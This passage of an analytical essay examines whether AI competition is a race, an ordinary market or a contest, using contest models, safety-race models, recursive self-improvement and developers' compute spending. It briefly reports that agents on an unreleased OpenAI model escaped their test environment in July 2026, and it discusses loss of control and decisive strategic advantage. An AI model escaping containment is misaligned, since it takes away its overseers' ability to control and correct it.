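Anthropic compares countries mainly by how capable their best models are. In its May paper, it argues that the country that leads will shape the rules for AI, and that China's government would use a lead for repression and military advantage. On safety, it argues that if the two countries are nearly level, companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. Anthropic uses the word "race" but warns that it can wrongly suggest a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage.

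In Anthropic's June policy essay, Amodei calls for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. He objects to treating AI as trade policy, and compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing soldiers from the Second World War.

The Trump administration often treats AI as trade policy. Its 2025 AI Action Plan says the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that, for David Sacks, winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This definition makes market share the measure of success, and the government's support for exporting complete packages of American technology follows from it.

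These two aims lead to opposite policies on chips. If Nvidia sells $10 billion worth of H200s to Chinese developers, America's share of the chip market rises, but its lead in models may shrink. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to build its own. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls. That weakens Sacks's argument, though a ban can still speed up work a country has already begun.

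Market share is also an ambiguous measure of winning. By Akimitsu's figures, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, yet the six main Chinese developers earn roughly a tenth of what Anthropic and OpenAI do. A government that wants influence over how other countries use AI might care more about usage, while a company's shareholders would care more about revenue.

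Chinese official documents focus mainly on using AI throughout the economy. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main plan for AI, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state programme to build AGI would need.

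China's leaders care about their country's position in AI. A 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in the field by 2030. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told senior officials to "face up to the gap" in key technologies and to seize the initiative. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also say they want to build AGI. Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, but they suggest that China is competing more over adoption and self-sufficiency than over reaching AGI first.

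### Scholars who dispute the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, calls the idea of a US–Chinese race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", according to Transformer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar view that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

Arbel and Tokson object that a country can't win a race that has no end. Military technology spreads, so a lead lasts only until others catch up, unless the leader uses it to conquer or permanently disable its rival. They say politicians who want to do this should admit it. They also warn that talking about a race can start one. If the United States speeds up because it fears China, China may see the spending as a threat and speed up too. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

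Rendall and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that AI could be decisive, but they also oppose racing. They fear that the United States could lose, that the race could start a war, or that people could lose control of the AI. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so American policy could still avoid provoking it into a race.

The critics are convincing when they dispute that a race is already under way and leaves no choice, but less so about what happens if China changes course. Its best developers are only months behind and already want AGI, so a government that now favours using AI in factories and hospitals could redirect them fairly quickly. Graylin takes a middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the competition and its risks are real but that the story of a decisive race needs closer examination.

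### Do companies lead governments into the language of a race?

Since at least 2017, companies have used the threat from China to ask for money and to resist regulation. That year, Altman sought billions in public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, Transformer reports. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. OpenAI's comments on the 2025 Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. The AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of large technology companies, finds that people with industry motives have used the arms-race argument most.

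Governments had their own reasons to describe AI development as a race. He and Heeks, who reviewed writing on an "AI cold war", find that state actors and policy commentators largely drive that framing, because they see AI's military uses as vital to national security. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI in 2024. People also move between government and AI companies. Chhabra advised the Biden White House on technology before joining Anthropic, and Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main AI officials, used to be a managing director at Scale AI. Scale AI's chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win the "AI war".

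The events of 2026 show more about who has influence, because companies and officials sometimes wanted different things. In May, Sacks and technology leaders called the White House before the signing ceremony, and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that the calls helped derail the ceremony. The loudest public objection to the draft order was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. The order Trump signed twelve days later cut the review from 90 days to 30.

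In June, the government restricted Anthropic's models over the risk of cyberattacks and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, despite concern about China. At the end of the month, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that these moves could help Chinese rivals. Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to allow them, and the H200 decision favored Nvidia. Companies seem to have supplied much of the language of a race, but it has worked best when officials already wanted the policy it was used to support.

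## Contest models and the idea of a decisive lead

Calling AI competition a race implies that coming first is worth a lot. Economists study this kind of rivalry with contest models, in which every competitor spends resources trying to win but only the winner gets the prize.

### The standard contest

In the standard model, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, n developers compete for a prize worth V. Developer i spends xᵢ and can't recover the money if it loses. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending, X, so its expected payoff is

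V × xᵢ / X − xᵢ

Spending one more dollar raises the chance of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X². The developer keeps adding dollars until the last one brings in exactly a dollar:

V × (X − xᵢ) / X² = 1

If the developers are equal, each spends the same amount x, so X = nx and the others together spend (n − 1)x. Substituting gives

x = V(n − 1) / n²

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives a more general version and shows that this equilibrium is unique.

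Suppose the prize is worth $900 million. With three developers, each spends $200 million, for a total of $600 million. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $300 million, so its expected profit is $100 million. If a fourth developer joins, each spends only about $169 million, but total spending rises to $675 million and each developer's expected profit falls to about $56 million.

If all three developers halved their spending, each would still win a third of the time and would keep $200 million on average instead of $100 million. The extra spending would be wasted in a pure contest, but in AI it also produces better models, which customers can use whoever wins.

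Unequal rivals spend less than equal ones. If two developers both value the prize at $900 million, each spends $225 million. If one of them values it at only $300 million, that developer spends about $56 million and its rival about $169 million. Economists call the weaker side's drop in spending the discouragement effect.

People in laboratory contests usually spend more than the formula predicts. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta, 2014) reports median overspending of 72% across 30 experiments. At that rate, the three developers would spend $1,032 million on a prize worth $900 million. In one experiment, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize of zero, apparently because they liked winning. Heavy spending can therefore come from a wish to win as well as from a valuable prize. Even a large V may consist entirely of a monopolist's profit from sales, so the model fits the market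 framing as well as it fits the contest framing.

### Do laggards give up or fight harder?

In the standard contest model, everyone chooses at once, so nobody can be ahead. Patent-race models add time. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows how a tiny head start can end a race. In its example, research is profitable for one firm but loses money if two firms continue until one makes the discovery. A firm's chance of success grows with its experience, so the firm that started first will be first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival. It won't leave after that, and the rival would lose money by staying. The rival foresees this and drops out immediately.

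The laggard keeps competing if it has some way to jump ahead. For example, if research has two stages, a lucky laggard may finish the first before the leader does. The laggard may also overtake a leader that learns of its progress only after a delay. Both are possible in AI development. Reasoning models opened a new stage in which several developers caught up with OpenAI within months, and developers use new models internally before rivals can see them. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), delays in seeing rivals' progress also make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

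Economists disagree about how hard a laggard works if it stays. In Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), the leader does more research than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003) assumes that past research keeps contributing to a firm's chance of success, so a firm that knows a lot can ease off, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski's examples include Intel, which promised to match a rival's low-power chip within about a year of its launch in 2000. But in a laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), participants tried hardest when tied and least when behind.

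Google behaved more like Doraszelski's follower in 2026. In July its staff felt a step behind competitors, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), and one DeepMind employee said the company had neglected coding agents while it defended its search engine against ChatGPT. By the end of November Google had released four Gemini 4 models within weeks. SpaceX, whose Grok models also trail, rents much of its data-centre capacity to the leaders, which is closer to giving up, although it still develops Grok. Two companies are too few to show which theory is right, but neither dropped out when it fell behind.

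### Rivalry and skimped safety

A developer can also try to catch up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

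A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting an equally safe rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when

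s × e / μ = 1 / n

which gives s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, when they dislike one another more, and when capability matters less to the result.

The next table applies the model's formulas to a case in which μ = 2. It gives the probability of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
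|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while one that has no information must plan for the average case. This does not always hold, since public information can be safer than private information when capability and enmity are both low.

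The model leaves out several things that make real developers more careful. In the model, the race has one finish, safety always slows a team down, and safer products don't attract customers. Teams also choose their safety level only once, so a team can't promise to be careful for as long as its rivals are. Monitoring is useful in the slowdown game because teams can make such promises there. The model also understates one risk, because only the winner can cause a disaster in it, when a careless laggard could cause one too.

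Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a newer model of such a race, in which three developers progress from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, it would take 69 months, and the risk would be about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at that speed. The result shows how much a contest could matter in such a scenario, but it doesn't show that developers are actually in such a contest.

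There is a little evidence on how people behave in a safety race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. Participants chose it more often after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

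That last result is tentative because the researchers looked at race position only after their planned tests. In those tests, they found no significant effect on behaviour from either a higher maximum risk or a person's attitude to risk. If the result holds up, laggards may cut back when catching up requires spending money, but take more chances when they can catch up by sacrificing safety.

### A contest with many dimensions

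Developers compete on many skills at once, and the one that is best at coding may not be best at writing. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models this as a contest in which each developer divides its investment among several skills. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted by the importance of each skill, minus the cost of the investment.

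Developers that turn investment into skills in similar ways end up with similar models. Differences in how they do this can lead them to specialise. In one example, each of two developers is four times as productive as its rival in one skill, and each invests only in that skill. Diminishing returns can also let a developer that is behind catch up, because it can still make improvements that need little investment.

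Raman and colleagues compare these ideas with data from LM Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. LM Arena turns the votes into ratings. If one model leads another by 100 points, voters prefer its answer about 64% of the time.

The top of the leaderboard has become crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers improved more in categories where they trailed by more, as one would expect if those behind try harder to catch up. Each extra 10 points behind was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement when the developer's next leading model came out.

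Raman and colleagues found that some differences between developers lasted. After allowing for each developer's overall strength and the difficulty of each category, 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category stayed above or below average in every quarter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long queries, and Google's and Meta's at creative writing and long conversations. Use of models on OpenRouter also became less concentrated, with the effective number of developers (the inverse of the HHI) rising 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

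These findings fit a market of competing but different products. They are weaker evidence against a decisive lead, because LM Arena ranks only the models that developers submit to it. Voters may also see little difference between two good answers to an everyday question, even if one model is much better at research. And the study can't show that leaderboards caused developers to catch up.

### How a lead could become decisive

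If followers erase a lead within months, it is worth little more than a few months of higher prices. For the prize to exceed the profit from sales, the lead has to last, or the leader has to use it to gain something that followers can't undo, such as military superiority. The main argument that AI could make this possible is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. It has five steps:

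1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. Research goes faster as a result.
3. Faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed it up again.
4. The leader uses its best models before anyone else can, so followers do their research with weaker ones.
5. The leader gains a lasting advantage before followers catch up.

Gan's scenario shows how a short delay could turn into a large gap. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. The leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and three months to cover the second. A follower on the same path but four months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished.

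But the follower would still finish four months later. Acceleration widens the gap in capability but not the gap in time, as long as both follow the same path. The lead becomes decisive only if the leader uses those four months to stop the follower or to move onto a faster path, for example by getting most of the available chips.

### How far AI has automated AI research

According to Anthropic's figures, AI is taking on more of the judgment in research as well as the coding. In one test, Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in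 August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

The gain in speed is smaller than one might expect from those figures. In August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's November estimates imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

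A company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its research much. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a research project's time, and AI reduces that to nothing. The project still takes 70% as long, so research is only about 1.4 times as fast. Running experiments and interpreting the results then become the main limits.

AI wrote 75% of Google's new code by 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and one complex code migration went six times faster than a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Yet in October, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more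 compute and investment.

Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November. Google released several models in the weeks after the October measurements, so something may have changed. He may also have used the term loosely, to mean any help AI gives its developers. The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, but it could already be out of date.

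The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. This shows that Anthropic takes the first three steps of the argument seriously. It is less clear that Anthropic expects a decisive lead, because a carmaker could also warn investors that it will lose to rivals unless it automates its factories.

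The fourth step has the least support so far. The Decoder reports that some Google DeepMind employees are allowed to use Claude Code, so at least one of Anthropic's main rivals can do research with Anthropic's tools. Anthropic could prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, but it earns most of its revenue from recent models, so holding each one back for half a year would risk much of its income.

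### Leaks, scarce chips and slow adoption

The best-supported objection to the idea of a decisive lead is that knowledge leaks. Followers learn from papers, new employees and leading models' answers, and have stayed about four months behind on general capability. In Gan's model, developers that published every finding immediately would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the risk its research added. In practice, knowledge leaks more slowly and less completely.

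Automated research could also make leaks rarer. Followers can't distil a model used only inside the company that built it, and AI systems that do research don't move to competitors as human researchers sometimes do. The four-month lag comes from a period when people did most of the research and developers sold their best models, so it may not hold if both change.

Another objection is that research needs chips as well as ideas. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress in the most extreme future that Anthropic described in June. That limit could be severe. If the pace of research is the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the amount of compute, AI that does the work of a hundred times as many researchers makes research only ten times as fast with the same compute. But if researchers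 already have more ideas than they have chips to test them on, a hundred times as many ideas will hardly help.

Which case is more accurate depends on how much better AI becomes at choosing experiments. Claude has improved at picking the next step, which suggests that it could save some compute, though nobody has shown that it could save enough. The contest would also continue during a chip shortage, but the advantage would move from the developer with the best model to the one with the most compute, which gives companies and governments another reason to compete for chips.

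The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even a large technical lead would quickly bring economic power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because mistakes in fields such as medicine can do serious harm. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads in a similar way, a developer with a lead of a few months can't take over much of the economy before its rivals catch up.

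Adoption has sometimes been faster than this comparison suggests. Businesses adopted coding agents within about a year, for example, but programmers work on computers and can test the results quickly. Hospitals and building sites will probably take longer.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest for things a developer or a government can do alone, such as AI research or breaking into computer systems. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need customers to change anything before they could find the weaknesses in internet cryptography that they announced in December. But both companies had found such weaknesses by then, so a company hoping to exploit its discovery alone might have had little time.

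## Tests that separate a market from a contest

Nobody knows yet whether a lead in AI would be decisive, but developers already make expensive choices about chips, models and rivals. Some of those choices would make sense only if the developer expected to win something worth more than the profit from sales. Those choices are hard to identify because companies in an ordinary market would make most of the same ones.

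### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation helps to choose between explanations only if it is more likely under some than under others. The three explanations here are a competitive market, foreclosure for monopoly profit, and a contest for position. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking them equally likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observation under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

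Say that the chance of very heavy spending is 90% in a competitive market, 90% under foreclosure and 95% in a contest. An analyst who sees heavy spending should then put the probability of a contest at

0.95 / (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 35%

That is barely above the 33% they started with. Suppose a cloud company turns down an offer for its chips that is worth more than any profit it could make by shutting out the buyer. If the chance of such a refusal is 5% in a market or under foreclosure, and 50% in a contest, the probability of a contest rises to 83%. The percentages are invented, but they show how one costly refusal can be better evidence than hundreds of billions of dollars of spending.

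Heavy spending fails this test in practice too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for the year and reports that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Any company with customers waiting would build more capacity, but so would one trying to foreclose rivals or one in a contest. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors had doubts about the returns in the weeks before Anthropic's listing. Those doubts don't distinguish a contest from a market either, because people have overbuilt railways and telephone networks in pursuit of ordinary profit.

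Talk of a race is just as weak as evidence, because it helps a company raise money and resist regulation whatever its motives. Even a sincere statement can be ambiguous. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models, according to Financial Express, but a company in an ordinary market, such as a maker of phone cameras, could say much the same about its products.

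High concentration can result from large fixed costs, the exclusion of rivals, or a contest that drives out the weaker side. Finding it together with heavy spending and excited language is weaker evidence of a contest than it may seem, because fast-growing demand and expensive training could produce all three without one.

### Compute for research and compute for customers

A developer short of compute has to choose between research and customers. In a competitive market, it gives chips to research only while the research will bring in more money later than the customers it turns away would pay now. In a contest, it gives research more chips than that. Foreclosure doesn't clearly imply a particular split, but a developer that wanted to keep chips from its rivals might reserve more than it could use for either purpose.

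Figures exist for only a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025, after using a larger share in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives OpenAI's projections to 2030, and Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives Epoch AI's estimates for three other developers. Tom's Hardware calculated the 2026 figures for Anthropic from the prospectus.

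| Developer and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Not given | Not given | About 50% |
| OpenAI, forecast to 2030 | Nearly $440bn | About $225bn | About 66% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9bn | At most $3.0bn | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, before its listing | $0.14bn | $0.04bn | 78% |
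| Z.ai, before its listing | $0.18bn | $0.01bn | 95% |

Z.ai's share is high mainly because it had few customers to serve, which makes it look the most like a company in a contest. A start-up with no customers would score 100% whether or not it was in a contest.

Comparing research compute with sales avoids this problem, and at Anthropic it gives the opposite trend. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, research's share of the company's compute spending rose from at least 51% to at least 66%, while research compute fell from at least $1.03 to at least $0.36 per dollar of revenue. Serving customers had become so much cheaper that research could take a larger share of compute spending even as it fell relative to revenue.

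A shortage of compute gives better evidence, because the developer has to give something up. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.3 billion in revenue from $2.4 billion of compute for paying customers, or $6.80 for each dollar. If it had moved $1 billion of compute from research to customers, and that compute had earned half the average rate, it would have immediately gained $3.4 billion in sales.

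Research may still have been the better use. Models less than six months old bring in about $27 billion per half-year, and Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on research compute in the half-year before. That is up to $4.60 of sales for each dollar of research compute, more than the $3.40 in the example. This overstates the return on research, because many customers would have kept using older models. It is also an average, while the decision depends on the return on the last dollar spent. Still, it shows that a company interested only in sales could have made the same choice. SiliconANGLE (2026) takes this view of the whole industry, treating training as part of the cost of goods sold.

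The categories are also blurred. Anthropic's internal use of Claude counts as research in these estimates, whatever the staff use it for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has been doubling about every month, so a growing part of "research" is running finished models. Some capacity can't move between uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may have no control over the chips that run its models on a partner's cloud.

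The answer can change again when measured in dollars. In *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, Jacobs reports that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025 and $7.5 billion on the cost of revenue. That makes research 72% of the two combined, far above Epoch AI's even split, partly because research spending includes salaries.

Google, Meta and SpaceX don't publish a split, so Epoch AI can estimate only their total computing capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX 0.6 million, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic. The most useful missing figure is how much a developer expects to earn from its last billion dollars of research. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is spending past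 the point where more research is profitable.

### How long the best models stay inside

A developer earns nothing from customers on a new model while it keeps the model to itself. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months after release, so every week of delay is expensive. A company in a competitive market should release a model as soon as it is ready. One aiming at foreclosure might use the model in its own products and sell only older models to competitors of those products. In a contest, a developer would keep the model for its own research even if it could safely sell it.

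The known gaps between training a model and releasing it are a few months long. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, seven months later. In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. If he meant the version released in June 2024, the gap was two to five months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI had a model good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not release it for months.

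More recent releases have no single date. In April 2026, OpenAI offered vetted users a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking abilities, a month after the ordinary version came out, according to *Release tension*. On 9 November, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations, Observer reports. An analyst who counted only general releases would class Mythos as still in-house, although some customers were paying for it.

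Developers may also delay a model's release for reasons unrelated to a contest, such as testing it for safety, finding enough chips to serve it, following a government's request, or trying to prevent distillation. In July 2026, OpenAI had a good reason not to sell an unreleased model yet, because agents running on it escaped from their test environment that month. The delay might otherwise look like a decision to hold back the better model, since OpenAI was using it internally and had cut the prices of its cheaper models that month, which suggests that it had some capacity to spare.

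Counting the months a developer keeps a model internal may also understate how much it gains by waiting. METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier rate but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times, according to Globaia. At twice the rate, a model kept internal for three months is as far ahead as one kept for six months used to be. At 1.3 to three times, the equivalent is about four to nine months.

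The decisive case would be a developer keeping a model for its own researchers even though the model had passed its safety tests, no government had asked the developer to withhold it, and the developer had enough chips to offer it to customers. Outsiders can't identify such a case because developers rarely publish when a model finished training, when staff began to use it, or why its release was delayed. Evaluators who work inside the companies could record all three.

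### Whether sales could repay $895 billion

An analyst can also estimate whether a developer's sales could plausibly cover its spending commitments. In a competitive market, a company commits only as much as it expects sales to cover. Under foreclosure, it may count on charging higher prices once its rivals run short of chips. In a contest, it may commit more than it expects to earn from sales because it expects the prize to make up the difference.

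Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would cost $89.5 billion a year, about a third more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion ($16.96 billion for the quarter).

Those sales also have to cover costs other than compute, which took about 45% of revenue in the third quarter and left 55% for compute. Tom's Hardware calculates a margin of 85% for the first half of the year, but that deducts only the cost of serving customers and leaves out staff and marketing. The commitments also pay for the chips that serve customers, so using 85% here would count part of the compute twice.

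Let a be the share of revenue left for compute, R the current annual revenue, g the yearly growth in sales, T the number of years, and C the total commitment. Customers repay the whole sum if

a × R × [(1 + g) + (1 + g)² + … + (1 + g)ᵀ] = C

With a at 55%, the sum in brackets has to reach

$895.4bn / (0.55 × $67.8bn) ≈ 24

Over ten years, that takes sales growth of about 15% a year. The table gives the growth needed under other assumptions.

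| Share of revenue left for compute | 5 years | 10 years | 19 years, to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71% | 21% | 5% |
| 55% | 58% | 15% | 2% |
| 70% | 48% | 11% | 0% |

The top row is possible if competition forces prices down. According to Sacra, which researches technology companies, Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The bottom row is close to Anthropic's current cash position. Excluding share-based pay and donations, which don't use cash, about 73% of third-quarter revenue was left for compute.

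The result depends more on the assumed contract term than on the margin. UA.News reports that Anthropic's contracts at the end of 2025 had terms of one to 20 years, so no single term is correct. The payment schedule is a firmer basis for the estimate. Anthropic expects to pay $447.5 billion over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030. If 55% of revenue is available, sales have to grow by about 43% a year to cover those payments. After 2030, the remaining commitments average only $30 billion a year.

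To pay for the contracts, Anthropic would need revenue of about $150 billion in 2028 and $310 billion in 2030. Growth of 43% a year is very fast for a company of this size, but Anthropic's sales grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* notes that the company's $65 billion run rate in July was a third of its projection for 2028, which puts that projection near $195 billion. PitchBook (2026) calculates that even its $965 billion valuation in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic and its investors therefore expected sales to cover the contracts without any further prize.

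About $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or cancellable, and without it the ten-year figure would drop from 15% to 11%. Anthropic also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and has since raised about $105 billion more from its listing and a private share sale. If it spent all of this on compute, growth of 11% a year would cover the rest of the bill to 2030. But customers would not have repaid the spending, since much of the money would have come from shareholders.

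The calculation is also too generous in leaving out interest and assuming that Anthropic buys no other compute. A company with $300 billion in sales could hardly serve its customers after 2030 with $30 billion of compute a year, and any extra contracts would raise the growth it needs.

OpenAI's plans depend on faster growth. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute, and that the figure had risen to $856 billion by July. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes to $40 billion a year. If 55% of that were left for compute, revenue would have to grow 24% a year to pay for the $856 billion over ten years, or 78% a year to pay for it over five. The 55% is probably optimistic, since The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026)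 reports that the company also expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027.

In early 2026, OpenAI forecast that its revenue would rise from $30 billion that year to about $283 billion in 2030, or roughly 75% a year. It expected to use up $218 billion in cash over four years and then generate $39 billion in 2030. At that rate, it would recover the money around the middle of 2035. That is a very long payback period, but the plan still depends on sales. Stan adds that projected cash burn improved to $278 billion in July even as the compute plan grew, so OpenAI seems to have expected customers to pay for the additional chips.

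Investors' forecasts can't rule out a contest, because a company could want both profit and control of compute and standards. An internal document showing that a board approved a contract it expected to lose money would be strong evidence of a contest. Even that would be ambiguous at Anthropic, which by law has to balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose and might accept a loss for the sake of safety research. Outsiders can't calculate whether Google's or Meta's models lose money, because neither company publishes separate revenue for them.

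### Who can buy compute

In a competitive market, a supplier sells chips to whoever pays most. A supplier practicing foreclosure refuses to sell to a rival when shutting that rival out is worth more than the sale. In a contest, it may refuse an even better offer. So far, rivals have been increasing their sales to AI developers. The maximum value of SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic rose from $84.5 billion in a confidential draft of the prospectus, which CNA reported in September, to $120.5 billion in the public version.

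Two things weaken this evidence for a market. SpaceX had a trailing model and the least compute of the five developers in Epoch AI's comparison, so it gave up little chance of finishing first. Some suppliers also earn money if their rival wins. Amazon, for example, has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

The larger gap in the data is that companies announce the contracts they sign but seldom the offers they refuse. A small developer that failed to get chips from Google would not appear in these figures. There is little sign that the leading developers have cornered the supply of chips, since Epoch AI finds that they do not use much of the world's AI compute. A better test will come early in 2027, when SpaceX can give notice to Anthropic. If SpaceX took back the chips for Grok even though Anthropic had offered more than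 Grok could earn with them, that would support the contest framing.

### What laggards do, and whether leads last

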